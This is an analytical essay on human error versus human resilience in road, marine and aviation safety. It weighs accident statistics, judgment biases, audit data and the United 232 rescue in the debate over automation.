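Wróbel (2021), in *Searching for the origins of the myth*, looked for the source of the 80 percent figure, which the title calls a myth, and found that writers had confused the terms "human error", "human factor" and "human element". The confusion affects the numbers because a count of human factors can be much higher than a count of errors. For example, a tired officer on a badly designed bridge is a human factor in an accident even if the officer makes no mistake.

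*Human error in marine accidents* (Sánchez Beaskoetxea Gómez, Basterrechea Iribar et al., 2021) examined who made the errors described in the marine accident reports that the NTSB published between June 1975 and September 2017. Crews made fewer than half of the human errors, though they may have contributed to half or more of the accidents, because several people can make errors in the same accident. Others who made errors included shipping companies and maritime pilots, who come aboard to guide ships through local waters. A ship without a crew would still belong to a company and might still need a pilot, so people could still make some of these errors. The NTSB's reports are not a random sample of the world's shipping accidents, so the proportion could be different elsewhere.

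### What removing the person would prevent

All three figures describe accidents that happened with people in charge. To estimate from them how many accidents removing those people would prevent, we have to assume that the replacement would have avoided every accident involving human error, caused none of its own, and matched people's performance on every journey that ended safely. The accident records contain no evidence for any of these assumptions, and the removal model showed how much the estimate depends on the last one.

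If NHTSA repeated its survey after every car had become driverless, researchers would have to assign most of the critical reasons to vehicles. The vehicles' share might well reach 94 percent, whether the country had two million crashes or two hundred. That would not mean that bringing back human drivers would prevent 94 percent of the crashes.

The 94 percent figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of crashes that automation could prevent. It excludes an estimated 26,000 crashes that researchers attributed to slick roads, and a cautious automated car might have slowed down enough to avoid some of those.

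*Common misunderstandings about the human element*, from the marine engineers' institute IMarEST, makes the opposite case for shipping. It argues that removing a person also removes some of the error checking, which may make a system more prone to failure. This also assumes something, namely that the machine checks less well than the person did. The paper's stronger argument is that smaller crews mean more fatigue and heavier workloads for those who remain.

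The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, tried to estimate the share of car crashes that automation could prevent. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes how IIHS researchers reviewed more than 5,000 case files from NHTSA's survey. They sorted the drivers' contributions into errors of perception, prediction, planning and execution, plus incapacitation, which covers drink, drugs, illness and sleep. They then assumed that every vehicle was self-driving and that this would prevent all crashes caused only by perception errors and all crashes involving an incapacitated driver. Perception errors alone accounted for 23 percent of crashes and incapacitation for 10 percent, so under these assumptions automation would prevent about a third.

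The researchers assumed that sensors would work perfectly and systems would never malfunction, which favours automation. But they also assumed that automated cars would take the same risks as people, which may make the estimate too low. If a driver was speeding and also failed to see a pedestrian, for example, the crash stays in the remaining two-thirds. Planning and deciding errors, such as speeding and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to about 40 percent of the crashes. The IIHS argued that automation could prevent these only if developers put safety ahead of passengers' wish to arrive sooner and also solved the problem of predicting what other road users will do. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona eventually detected the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg, but did not predict that she would cross in front of it, and killed her.

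Companies working on automated vehicles objected to the assumption about risk, saying they were programming their cars to prevent far more kinds of crash (Insurance Journal, *Autonomous Car Makers at Odds With Insurance Industry Study*, 2020). Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition of companies, nonprofits and academic institutions, put the avoidable share at 72 percent (Reuters, *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows*, 2020). Adding the 40 percent of crashes with planning and deciding errors to the institute's third gives roughly the same figure, although some crashes could belong to both groups.

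The industry was right that a car needn't speed just because people do. But programming a car to obey the limit is much easier than making sure it copes with everything else, and the 72 percent estimate still depends on both. The two sides used largely the same crashes, but their estimates differed by a factor of two because they disagreed about how cars that barely existed yet would drive. Only the cars' own records could settle the disagreement. The early results favour the industry. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a later study from the same institute, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

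The accident statistics give the hazard view some support. Investigators of road, air and sea accidents, working in different decades and with different methods, have repeatedly found that people's actions are often among the events leading up to an accident. On the roads and in commercial aviation, those people are mostly the ones at the controls. Some of this agreement may reflect hindsight bias, since all of the investigators knew the outcome. But hindsight bias can't explain a driver who fell asleep, or most of the 53 cases in which American commuter pilots flying by sight deliberately entered weather that required instruments. These are real failures that better design had not eliminated.

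Even if automation prevented only the third of crashes that the IIHS estimated, that would be about 720,000 of the 2.19 million crashes in NHTSA's survey. Automated cars could therefore cause several hundred thousand new crashes and still make the roads safer, as long as they were about as good as drivers at handling the dangers that drivers now avoid.

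## Biases in judging what caused an accident or a rescue

Nearly everyone who judges what caused an accident already knows how it ended. Knowing the outcome can lead to hindsight bias, which makes the outcome seem more foreseeable, and outcome bias, which makes the same decision seem worse when it ended badly. Suppose a pilot takes off with a 1 percent chance of meeting severe ice, meets it and crashes. Someone with hindsight bias thinks the pilot should have put the chance much higher than 1 percent. Someone with outcome bias may accept that figure but still rates the decision to take off worse than if the pilot had landed safely.

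### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports an experiment in which students at Israeli universities read short accounts of unfamiliar events and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. One account described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group heard nothing about the result. Four other groups were each told a different outcome, so three of the four heard something false. On average, students who heard nothing gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Students who heard nothing gave a Gurkha victory 21 percent, while those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38 percent.

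Hearing an outcome raised the probability that students assigned to it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts they considered relevant. Those who believed the British had won gave a lot of weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it much less. An investigator who knows that an aircraft crashed may similarly pick out the one warning, among many, that turned out to matter.

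Some of this could be reasonable, because a Gurkha victory would be evidence that the Gurkhas were stronger than the account suggested. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the result. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who didn't know it. Another group guessed how uninformed students had answered, and knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Investigators face a similar task when they ask what a reasonable pilot would have foreseen.

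FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. The successful attempt had 890 participants, and knowing the outcome shifted their judgments by 0.6 standard deviations on average. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain even for short stories about strangers, and none of these experiments measured it in people investigating a real crash.

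### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told participants the odds, so learning the outcome gave them no good reason to rate a decision differently. In one case a physician decided on a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but killed 8 percent of patients. Twenty students rated the quality of thinking behind this and other decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. In another experiment a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision averaged 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

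This bias has held up better in replication. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found that evaluations of the decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between endings. The difference was still 0.64 among participants who said outcomes shouldn't count.

Baron and Hershey accepted that outcomes can be a useful clue when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. A commission investigating a space shuttle accident, for example, can reasonably start by suspecting a bad decision. But people keep relying on the outcome even after they have all the facts.

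Professionals, too, can judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which an anesthetic had harmed a patient. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that described identical care but replaced a temporary injury with a permanent one, or the reverse. Reviewers saw one version and didn't know the purpose of the study. In 15 of the 21 pairs, they judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

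This result matters most for the hazard view because accident files consist almost entirely of bad outcomes. If reviewers had judged the same actions on uneventful days, they would probably have called fewer of them errors. Agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out this bias. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) reports that 42 anesthesiologists agreed well beyond chance on whether human error was present in 48 mishaps, but they were all reading about mishaps and could have shared the same bias.

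### Character and situation

Attribution bias is the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character rather than their situation. Baron and Hershey quote a 1662 complaint that people are ingenious at finding the character defect that would explain someone's misfortune. Accident reports cite similar defects, such as "complacency" and "inadequate attention to procedures". In *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, Dekker objects that these are only other names for human error, which itself needs explaining.

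Bad outcomes seem to make the tendency worse. Baron and Hershey describe a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Elaine Walster, in which people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was greater. Walster suggested that people want to believe accidents can be controlled by correcting or punishing the bad people who cause them. In a 1981 experiment, nurses read about a colleague who had left a bed rail down, and the outcome affected how responsible they held the colleague. But "responsible" can also mean "deserving punishment", so neither experiment shows specifically that people misjudged the cause.

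Learning more about the situation can change an investigator's explanation of an accident. The researcher Scott Snook studied how American fighter pilots came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. In a passage that Dekker quotes, Snook says he started each analysis "hot and suspicious" and ended it "sympathetic and unnerved".

Dekker recommends asking whether similar people in the same situation would have done the same thing. The B-17 pilots would pass this test, because practically all pilots sometimes made such mistakes with the controls. But the person applying the test usually knows the outcome, and Fischhoff's students were poor at setting that knowledge aside when they guessed what others would have thought. Dekker goes too far in concluding that error doesn't exist as a separate kind of performance. Falling asleep at the wheel may be understandable, for instance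 after a double shift, and still be something a machine wouldn't do.

If any pilot would confuse two identical levers, hiring a different pilot won't help, but redesigning the levers would, and having a computer operate them might. Correcting for attribution bias therefore weakens the case for dismissing the pilot more than the case for automation. The bias favours the view of operators as a hazard mainly by drawing attention away from redesign.

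### What investigators look for

Investigators also tend to find the kinds of cause that their methods lead them to look for. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals and identified the accident model in each, which is the set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used complex but linear models and generally considered people, technology, organisation and information. The causes that investigators find reflect these assumptions and then become the problems to fix. According to an article published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), people rarely recognise the models explicitly.

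Lundberg and colleagues analysed manuals but did not give the same accident to several teams with different manuals, so we can't tell from their work how much the choice of model matters. It seems that it can matter a lot, since much of Heinrich's 88 percent came from allowing only one cause per accident.

Investigators' recommendations can also fail to address the causes they found. For example, an investigator might find that a display was confusing but recommend retraining because the company is more likely to agree to it. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues (2010) note that earlier researchers had identified cognitive and political biases in how investigators choose recommendations, and argue that other factors also influence the choice.

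### Bombers that did not return

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived long enough to be recorded. The usual illustration is the work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician in a statistical research group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the popular story, officers want to add armour where returning bombers have the most holes, and Wald tells them to add it where there are none because the planes hit in those places did not return.

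In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda don't advise the military on where to put armour. The strongest support is a later note by a colleague, W. Allen Wallis, who wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald devised methods for estimating which parts were really vulnerable.

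The mathematics is better documented. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of the memoranda, gives an example with 400 planes. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The other 20 don't return. The survivors took 102 hits without a loss, so anyone who looked only at them would conclude that hits are harmless.

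Wald assumed that enemy fire had brought down all the missing planes, and that a plane had the same chance, q, of surviving each hit. If 32 planes returned with one hit, then 32/q planes would have taken exactly one hit had the enemy been firing dummy bullets. For two hits the number is 20/q², and so on. Together these groups must make up the 80 planes that did not return untouched:

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

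The solution is about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15 percent chance of bringing a plane down.

Holbrook and colleagues apply Wald's reasoning to flight safety. Wald had no data on the planes that were lost. Aviation analysts instead have very little data on the flights that crews saved, and leaving out these recoveries favours the view of operators as a hazard. Wald could correct for his missing data because he knew how many planes had set out. Analysts can't do the same, because airlines know how many flights took off but not how many ran into trouble that would have become an accident if nobody had acted.

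### The same departure with two labels

Holbrook and colleagues also found that existing classifications of operators' behaviour conflate the quality of the behaviour with the quality of its results. Suppose a crew sees a storm growing on its published arrival route and turns two miles off the route before the controller has agreed. The plane lands safely, and the airline praises the crew for adapting. The next day, another crew with the same forecast and radar picture makes the same turn. A small storm that the radar didn't show throws a flight attendant against the ceiling, and the incident report lists a failure to follow procedure.

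The rules may not determine which label is right, because American regulations let a captain deviate from them as far as an emergency requires, and someone has to decide afterwards whether there was an emergency.

Suppose 100,000 crews face this choice and all turn off the route. In one version, turning leads to serious trouble once in 10,000 flights and staying on the route once in 1,000. In the other version, the risks are reversed.

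| Safer choice | Crews in trouble after turning | Crews that land safely after turning | Crews in trouble if all had stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off the route | 10 | 99,990 | 100 |
| Staying on the route | 100 | 99,900 | 10 |

Someone who reads only the incident reports will find that every crew departed from procedure by turning off the route, even if turning prevented 90 incidents. Studying only the successful flights creates the opposite bias, because turning will appear to work at least 99.9 percent of the time even if it caused 90 incidents. Judging which choice is safer requires data on crews that stayed on the route.

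Departures from procedure are also very common. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4 percent fully complied with the published arrival paths, even with a tolerance of 300 feet in altitude and a mile to either side. The reasons are unclear, though some flights may have been avoiding bad weather. If such departures had no effect on safety, investigators would still expect to find one in about 88 of every 100 accidents on those arrivals. Dekker reports that mechanics can't complete a third of aircraft maintenance jobs if they follow the formal procedures, and that almost all mechanics use unofficial documents. An investigator who looks for a violation after a maintenance accident will therefore usually find one.

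### Rescues

When the outcome is good, the same biases favor the view of operators as a resource. Students in Baron and Hershey's study rated a gambler more highly for winning, and people may similarly mistake a pilot's lucky gamble for good judgment. After a rescue, hindsight bias can make success look like the natural result of the crew's skill, and attribution bias can lead people to see heroism in what a well-trained crew did with a flyable aircraft.

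If people call improvisations errors when they fail and adaptations when they succeed, then adaptation succeeds by definition. Hollnagel and Dekker both hold that success and failure come from the same kinds of adjustment, and anyone who accepts this view also has to count the adjustments that went wrong.

Survivorship bias makes operators look more capable than they are when people judge them by celebrated rescues, such as the Hudson River landing. Suppose 100 crews try an improvised landing and 10 succeed. A book of great rescues might describe those 10 and omit the other 90, which would be recorded as accidents. Its readers would learn that such landings can succeed, but not that most fail.

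Some rescuers caused the problem they solved, as the surgical teams in the study of newborn babies usually had. Operators who report their own saves have an obvious reason to leave out their role in causing the problem. But Holbrook and colleagues found that pilots and controllers see adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job, which discourages them from reporting it. The record of saves probably contains too many spectacular successes and too few ordinary ones, so we can't say whether it overstates or understates what operators contribute overall.

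Researchers who look for resilience are also prone to finding what their model leads them to look for. Holbrook and colleagues asked operators for examples of resilient behaviour, and the operators gave them some. These examples are good evidence that the behaviour exists, but they don't measure how many accidents it prevents.

### Corrections that researchers have tested

Telling people to ignore the outcome doesn't work well. In Fischhoff's experiments, this instruction reduced the effect of knowing the outcome only from 10.8 to 9.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The replication by Aiyer and colleagues showed that outcomes influence even people who believe they shouldn't count.

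Warning people about hindsight bias has had some success. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals to rate an offender's risk of reoffending. The novices showed hindsight bias, and making them aware of it reduced it. The professionals showed no significant bias, but with 49 people across three conditions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one. The anesthesiologists in Caplan's study did show outcome bias, despite their experience.

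Showing reviewers both a good and a bad ending may reduce this bias. In Baron and Hershey's study, students rated the same decisions with good and bad outcomes, and gave both versions the same rating in 46 percent of pairs. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues showed participants only one ending and found a larger effect of outcome, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

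A more thorough correction would be to have reviewers judge a record that stops before the outcome, mixed in with records from uneventful flights so that they couldn't assume something had gone wrong. Fischhoff's students who weren't told the outcome were in roughly this position, but none of these researchers tried this method with working accident investigators.

Analysts applied Wald's correction for missing planes to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. Applying the same idea to rescues would mean choosing cases by how the trouble began, before anyone knows how it ended, and counting every attempt to deal with it.

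## Observations of routine operations

Researchers have to watch ordinary work to count every attempt to deal with trouble, including those that nobody would report. Many airlines do this with Line Operations Safety Audits. A trained observer who knows airline flying rides in the cockpit on a normal flight and fills in a standard form. The form covers threats (problems the crew has to deal with, such as a storm or a faulty instrument), the crew's errors, and undesired aircraft states (such as flying too fast or off the route).

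The audits sample an airline's whole operation, not just flights that went wrong, so they can show how often crews meet a given problem. They are less informative about what crews do well. According to Holbrook and colleagues, observers have detailed codes for errors but describe good work in free-text notes, which are hard to compare. Observers also concentrate on how crews respond to a threat, and can miss what crews did to avoid one. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) quotes a pilot who listens in on the flight attendants' calls and realised from them that a passenger might be falling ill. An observer would probably have seen the pilot's headset but not known that the pilot was following those calls.

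Flight recorders log hundreds of variables, and airlines search the recordings for flights that crossed a preset limit. A recording can show what a pilot did but not why. Pilots can explain why in interviews, but their accounts depend on memory.

Pilots and controllers also send in voluntary reports, nearly 2,000 a week to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System alone. They choose what to report, and a local problem can distort the totals. For the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a joint group of American regulators and industry experts reviewed 734 of these reports. Almost 60 percent involved aircraft straying sideways from their route. The monthly count of these cases peaked at about the time that Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth introduced new departure routes, which the airports then withdrew.

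### Malfunctions on one flight in five

The working group reported that audit observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20 percent of normal flights. Malfunctions were involved in more than half of the major incidents the group reviewed, but in only 15 percent of the accidents.

The group regarded the major incidents as cases where pilots had succeeded, but it warned against simple comparisons between these sources. They do not establish that crews nearly always stop malfunctions from becoming accidents. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) reports that the review covered only 26 accidents, so 15 percent is about four. An audit observer also notes any fault that the crew has to deal with, while an accident investigator lists only those that mattered.

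Many of the faults are probably minor. In the voluntary reports, they were typically problems with the flight management computer, such as a map display that had shifted. The working group said that most malfunctions don't lead to accidents or incidents. However, it was describing flights with pilots on board, so we can't tell from this how many malfunctions would have been harmless without pilots.

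Crews adapt to much more than broken equipment. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered into the computer. Observers recorded bad weather on almost 60 percent of flights, though they counted everything from light turbulence to severe thunderstorms. Flying an airliner therefore involves a lot of adjustment, but these figures aren't evidence that a person has to make the adjustments, since a computer can also change a route.

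Some of pilots' work exists because designers expected a pilot to be there. For example, some holding patterns in navigation databases are wrong, so pilots have to check them. A company building an aircraft without a pilot would need to correct the database or find another way to check it. The working group concluded that the aviation system relies on pilots to reduce risk. This is a good reason not to remove pilots from existing aircraft without changing anything else, but it is a weaker argument against aircraft designed to fly without them.

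The audits also include many flights on which crews departed from normal practice and landed safely. An approach is unstable when the aircraft is too high, too fast or otherwise badly set up for landing, and airlines generally tell crews to climb away and try again. Crews did so on only 3 percent of unstable approaches. They landed within all limits on 87 percent. On the other 10 percent, they landed safely but outside some limit, such as a little too far down the runway.

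Someone who sees pilots as a resource could say that they judged these approaches well, and someone who sees them as a hazard could say that they were lucky. Of the crews who climbed away instead, 98 percent exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. The audits can't show which choice was safer because accidents are so rare. At the worldwide accident rate for jets from 2007 to 2016, an airline that audited 10,000 flights would expect about 0.016 accidents.

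### Holbrook's ratio

Jon Holbrook, the NASA researcher who led the response to Uber, used the 20 percent figure in a thought experiment in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). He started with the 244 million jet departures and 388 accidents worldwide from 2007 to 2016. If human error contributed to 80 percent of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20 percent of the flights that ended safely, they did so on about 48.8 million flights.

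NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the American pilots' union magazine, said that pilots had intervened to keep flights safe about 157,000 times for every time human error contributed to an accident. This figure is 48.8 million divided by 310. The magazine printed the article alongside an appeal against smaller crews.

The arithmetic is right, but the ratio counts every malfunction that a crew managed, however harmless, and only those errors that ended in an accident. Audit observers also see crews make errors on flights that land safely, and counting these would make the ratio much smaller. To judge whether pilots make flying safer, we need to compare the accidents they prevent with the accidents they cause.

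Suppose a fraction p of the 48.8 million malfunctions would have ended in an accident if nobody had acted. The crews then prevented 48.8 million × p accidents. This exceeds 310 only if

p > 310 / 48,800,000, or about 1 in 157,000

So the ratio is a break-even point. If one malfunction in 157,000 would have caused an accident, crews prevented as many accidents by managing malfunctions as human error contributed to. Automation might have prevented some of those accidents itself, and these shouldn't count as accidents that only a crew could prevent. The last column of the table assumes that automation would have prevented 99 percent of the accidents that crews prevented.

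| Malfunctions that would cause an accident if nobody acted | Accidents prevented, compared with nobody acting | Accidents prevented, compared with automation that handles 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 488 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 49 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | 0.5 |

Pilots very probably pass the test when the alternative is an empty cockpit in one of today's airliners. They need to have prevented only about 31 accidents a year worldwide, and today's airliners depend on somebody to deal with an engine fire. But nobody proposes removing the pilots without changing anything else. When the alternative is automation that handles 99 percent of the dangerous malfunctions, the break-even point is about 1 in 1,570, and pilots are much less clearly above it.

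Errors in the 20 percent figure hardly matter. If the true share were 10 percent, the first break-even point would rise from 1 in 157,000 to 1 in 79,000, which is still very low. Two simplifications make pilots look worse than they are. The 310 accidents include some caused by a supervisor's or mechanic's error, and the 48.8 million interventions exclude storms and conflicts with other traffic. The calculation also ignores accidents that the automation would cause.

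The conclusion therefore depends on how many malfunctions are dangerous and how many of those a machine could handle. Audits can't provide either number because every audited flight had a crew. NASA's simulator experiment on crew size comes closer because some of its pilots had to manage failures alone. Holbrook's calculation isn't evidence that pilots prevent 157,000 accidents for each one they cause, and he didn't claim it was.

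### What NASA learned from pilots, controllers and recordings

In the 2019 study that followed from this argument, Holbrook and colleagues looked directly for routine adaptation. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe a specific unexpected event. The pilots mostly described undramatic actions, such as slowing down for the aircraft ahead, working out early whether they would need to "buy time", or putting off a decision until they knew more. One crew that had hit a bird warned the aircraft behind over the shared radio frequency, which took some effort and did not benefit their own flight.

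The researchers also questioned 12 air traffic controllers, who had an average of 33 years' experience. Ten said that they showed resilient performance at least once in every session at their position, and a controller works several sessions in a shift. Nine said that they made decisions not explicitly covered by the rules at least once a week. These numbers are hard to interpret because the researchers had just given the controllers a presentation on the principles of resilience engineering, and few experienced professionals would then say that they never show resilience.

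None of the controllers had ever described this kind of good work in detail in a safety report. The reporting system doesn't encourage it. Its analysts can choose from 14 categories of anomaly and 17 of primary problem, but only four for the controller's response. The British and Irish air traffic services have tried recording good practice instead. Their observers watch for a short list of habits, such as how controllers scan and listen, so these records also cover only a small part of the work.

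Flight recordings don't depend on what people remember or consider worth mentioning. The NASA team analysed 1,000 flights, half of which had been going too fast as they descended through 1,000 feet. They trained an algorithm to recognise the conditions that usually came before the excess speed, then searched the other 500 flights for any that had seemed to be heading for the same problem. On one, the target speed was unusually high. When it was lowered, the nose rose slightly, the aircraft slowed and the algorithm's estimate of the risk fell sharply.

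This is a promising way to find saves that nobody reported, because it starts by looking for trouble rather than for rescues. But the team illustrated it with only two flights and didn't estimate how often such corrections happen. The algorithm may also have wrongly predicted excess speed for some flights that would have slowed down in time anyway. Even its correct predictions were only of excess speed, which is a warning sign but rarely leads to a crash.

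The team also studied 980 departures from Barcelona. Before take-off, pilots must check the rudder and other control surfaces by moving them through their full range, but they can choose when. Nearly half did this while turning onto the taxiway beside the runway, and none did it before starting to taxi. The researchers suggest that pilots wait until they have little else to do and can tell that take-off is near. That explanation is plausible, and the clustering shows that variation between crews isn't random. Nobody has shown that checking at that turn is safer than checking elsewhere.

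Michael Stewart, a co-author of the study, had earlier found with others that only 12.4 percent of arrivals fully matched the published routes. That figure is similarly ambiguous about safety, because a track looks the same whether the crew avoided a storm, accepted a shortcut from a controller, or made a mistake.

Pilots sometimes make up for weaknesses in the automation. One airline told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that crews couldn't correctly program one type of flight computer to reach a given altitude by a given point, although the entry looked right at a glance. Pilots regularly went back to simpler settings and did the calculations themselves. This supports the view of operators as a resource, but better software could remove the need for the workaround.

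### How crews respond when equipment fails

Two reviews sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration looked more closely at what crews do after equipment fails. Chandra and colleagues examined 20 voluntary reports from 2021 and 2022, each about a fault that could have affected control of the aircraft. Crews had trouble working out what was wrong in about half of the events, often because a warning came and went or the instruments disagreed. In nearly all the events, the crew couldn't fix the fault in the air. Most crews turned back or landed somewhere else.

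Pilots in these events therefore helped less by repairing faults than by knowing when to stop. That may be valuable, but it is also a fairly simple rule for a machine to follow, at least once it has recognised that something is wrong. Deciding whether to believe a warning was often harder. One crew saw the oil temperature rising in an engine and found no guidance in the checklist and no other instrument to confirm the reading. They shut the engine down and diverted, which may have prevented a fire or, if the reading was wrong, lost them a healthy engine.

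Another crew helped cause the problem they later solved. They found a fault before take-off, disagreed about what the checklist required and flew an unsafe aircraft. On the final approach, the first officer's switch failed to disconnect the autopilot. The pilots realised why, swapped roles and landed using the captain's controls. An auditor could fairly record both an error and a recovery, while someone counting only safe landings would miss the error.

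A safe landing may make a crew's performance look better than it was. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier research by Barbara Burian and Immanuel Barshi on 107 voluntary reports of emergencies and abnormal events, of which only 25 described a situation that the crew had handled well. The share among all emergencies may be higher, because pilots may be more likely to report an event that went badly. The finding still suggests that aircraft often have enough safety margin for a mediocre response to succeed.

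Cockpit design can also improve how crews respond to failures. In a study of 476 accidents from 1990 to 2000, also cited by Chandra and colleagues, crews responded inappropriately to a system failure in 25 percent of cases involving older aircraft and 4 percent involving the newest. The researchers treated the manufacturer's manual as correct even when the airline had told its pilots otherwise, so some of the responses counted as inappropriate followed instructions. If most of the difference is real, better cockpits have made pilots much better at dealing with failures, and removing pilots now would lose more than it would have in 1990.

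The other review, by Sarter and colleagues, covered 92 publications and 14 accidents in which the crew had prevented a worse outcome. Because the crew helped in all 14, these accidents can't show how often crews succeed. The researchers also compared five accidents in which aircraft had lost power from both engines. They attributed the very different outcomes partly to the crews' actions and partly to circumstances. This comparison is fairer because it groups cases by what went wrong and includes crews who failed, but five cases are too few to measure a success rate. The researchers concluded that aviation still needs data on resilient behaviour in daily operations.

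### Recoveries in the operating theatre

Recoveries are easier to link to outcomes in surgery, because patients die much more often than airliners crash. *Human factors and cardiac surgery*, by the surgeon Marc de Leval and colleagues (2000), reports the main results of the project that included the operations on newborn babies Reason described. The study covered 243 operations. By Reason's account, when a team compensated for a major problem, the patient escaped the added risk of death that came with it.

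This is stronger evidence than a cockpit audit can provide, because the researchers didn't select operations for their outcomes and could compare teams that recovered with teams that didn't. The comparison still doesn't prove that recovery saved the babies. Teams may have compensated for the problems that were easier to fix, and those babies might have had a better chance anyway. Whether a team compensated is also a judgment, and an observer who knows that a baby survived may be more likely to say the team did.

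A similar study of airline crews would need a type of failure that leads to accidents fairly often, and a record of every crew that faced it. Audits cover too few flights to include many such failures, but airlines already record nearly every flight. They could search those recordings for one type of failure, such as the loss of an engine soon after take-off, and check how each case ended. This would give an estimate of how often crews recover, but it would not show what a machine would have done in their place.

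## Sioux City, the Hudson River landing and other celebrated rescues

Some failures are so rare that an airline may have only one recording of them, or none. Most of what we know about how crews handle them comes from individual accidents. Three of the most famous are United 232 at Sioux City in 1989, US Airways 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009 and Qantas 32 at Singapore in 2010. Each aircraft suffered engine damage beyond what its designers had prepared for, and most or all of the people on board survived.

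### Steering a DC-10 with its engines

United 232 left Denver for Chicago on 19 July 1989 with 296 people on board. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the crew heard a loud bang at 37,000 feet, a little over an hour into the flight. The fan at the front of the tail engine had burst, disabling all three of the hydraulic systems that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A DC-10 pilot cannot move these surfaces by hand. The aircraft began to turn right and descend, and neither the first officer nor the captain, Al Haynes, could stop it with the controls. Haynes then reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level.

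With one working engine under each wing, the crew could still steer a little. Extra thrust on the left engine swings the nose to the right, which makes the aircraft bank and turn right. Extra thrust on both engines makes it climb. But an aircraft with fixed controls tends to return to one speed. If it slows down, it loses lift and sinks, which makes it speed up, gain too much lift and climb until it slows down again. This oscillation, called the phugoid, takes about a minute per cycle. The crew had to damp it with well-timed changes in thrust, while keeping the thrust of the two engines unequal to counter a constant pull to the right. A correction could take 20 to 40 seconds to work, so any made just before landing would come too late.

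An off-duty United instructor who trained and tested DC-10 pilots was travelling in first class and offered to help. He reached the cockpit 13 minutes after the failure, went back to look at the wings through the cabin windows, and then took over the throttles, one in each hand. United's maintenance centre in San Francisco could tell the crew nothing new, and its engineers were still gathering 15 minutes before the landing.

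Controllers at Sioux City, Iowa, had planned to use a 9,000-foot runway, but the aircraft lined up with a closed 6,600-foot runway where emergency vehicles were waiting. Haynes decided to continue rather than attempt another turn. Eighteen seconds before impact, he told the instructor to close the throttles, and the instructor answered that they would lose the aircraft if he did. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose dropped and the right wing went down. The aircraft hit the runway at roughly 215 knots, 44 minutes after the engine failed, then rolled over, broke up and caught fire. The crash killed 112 people, including a passenger who died a month later and is not included in the official count of 111. The other 184 survived.

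The NTSB then had other DC-10 pilots, including airline captains, instructors and test pilots, fly the same failure in a simulator. They could control speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but found it virtually impossible to control all four at once. Landing at a chosen point and speed was "a highly random event". The NTSB concluded that crews could not learn the manoeuvre through training and that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully on a runway. It thought Haynes's crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

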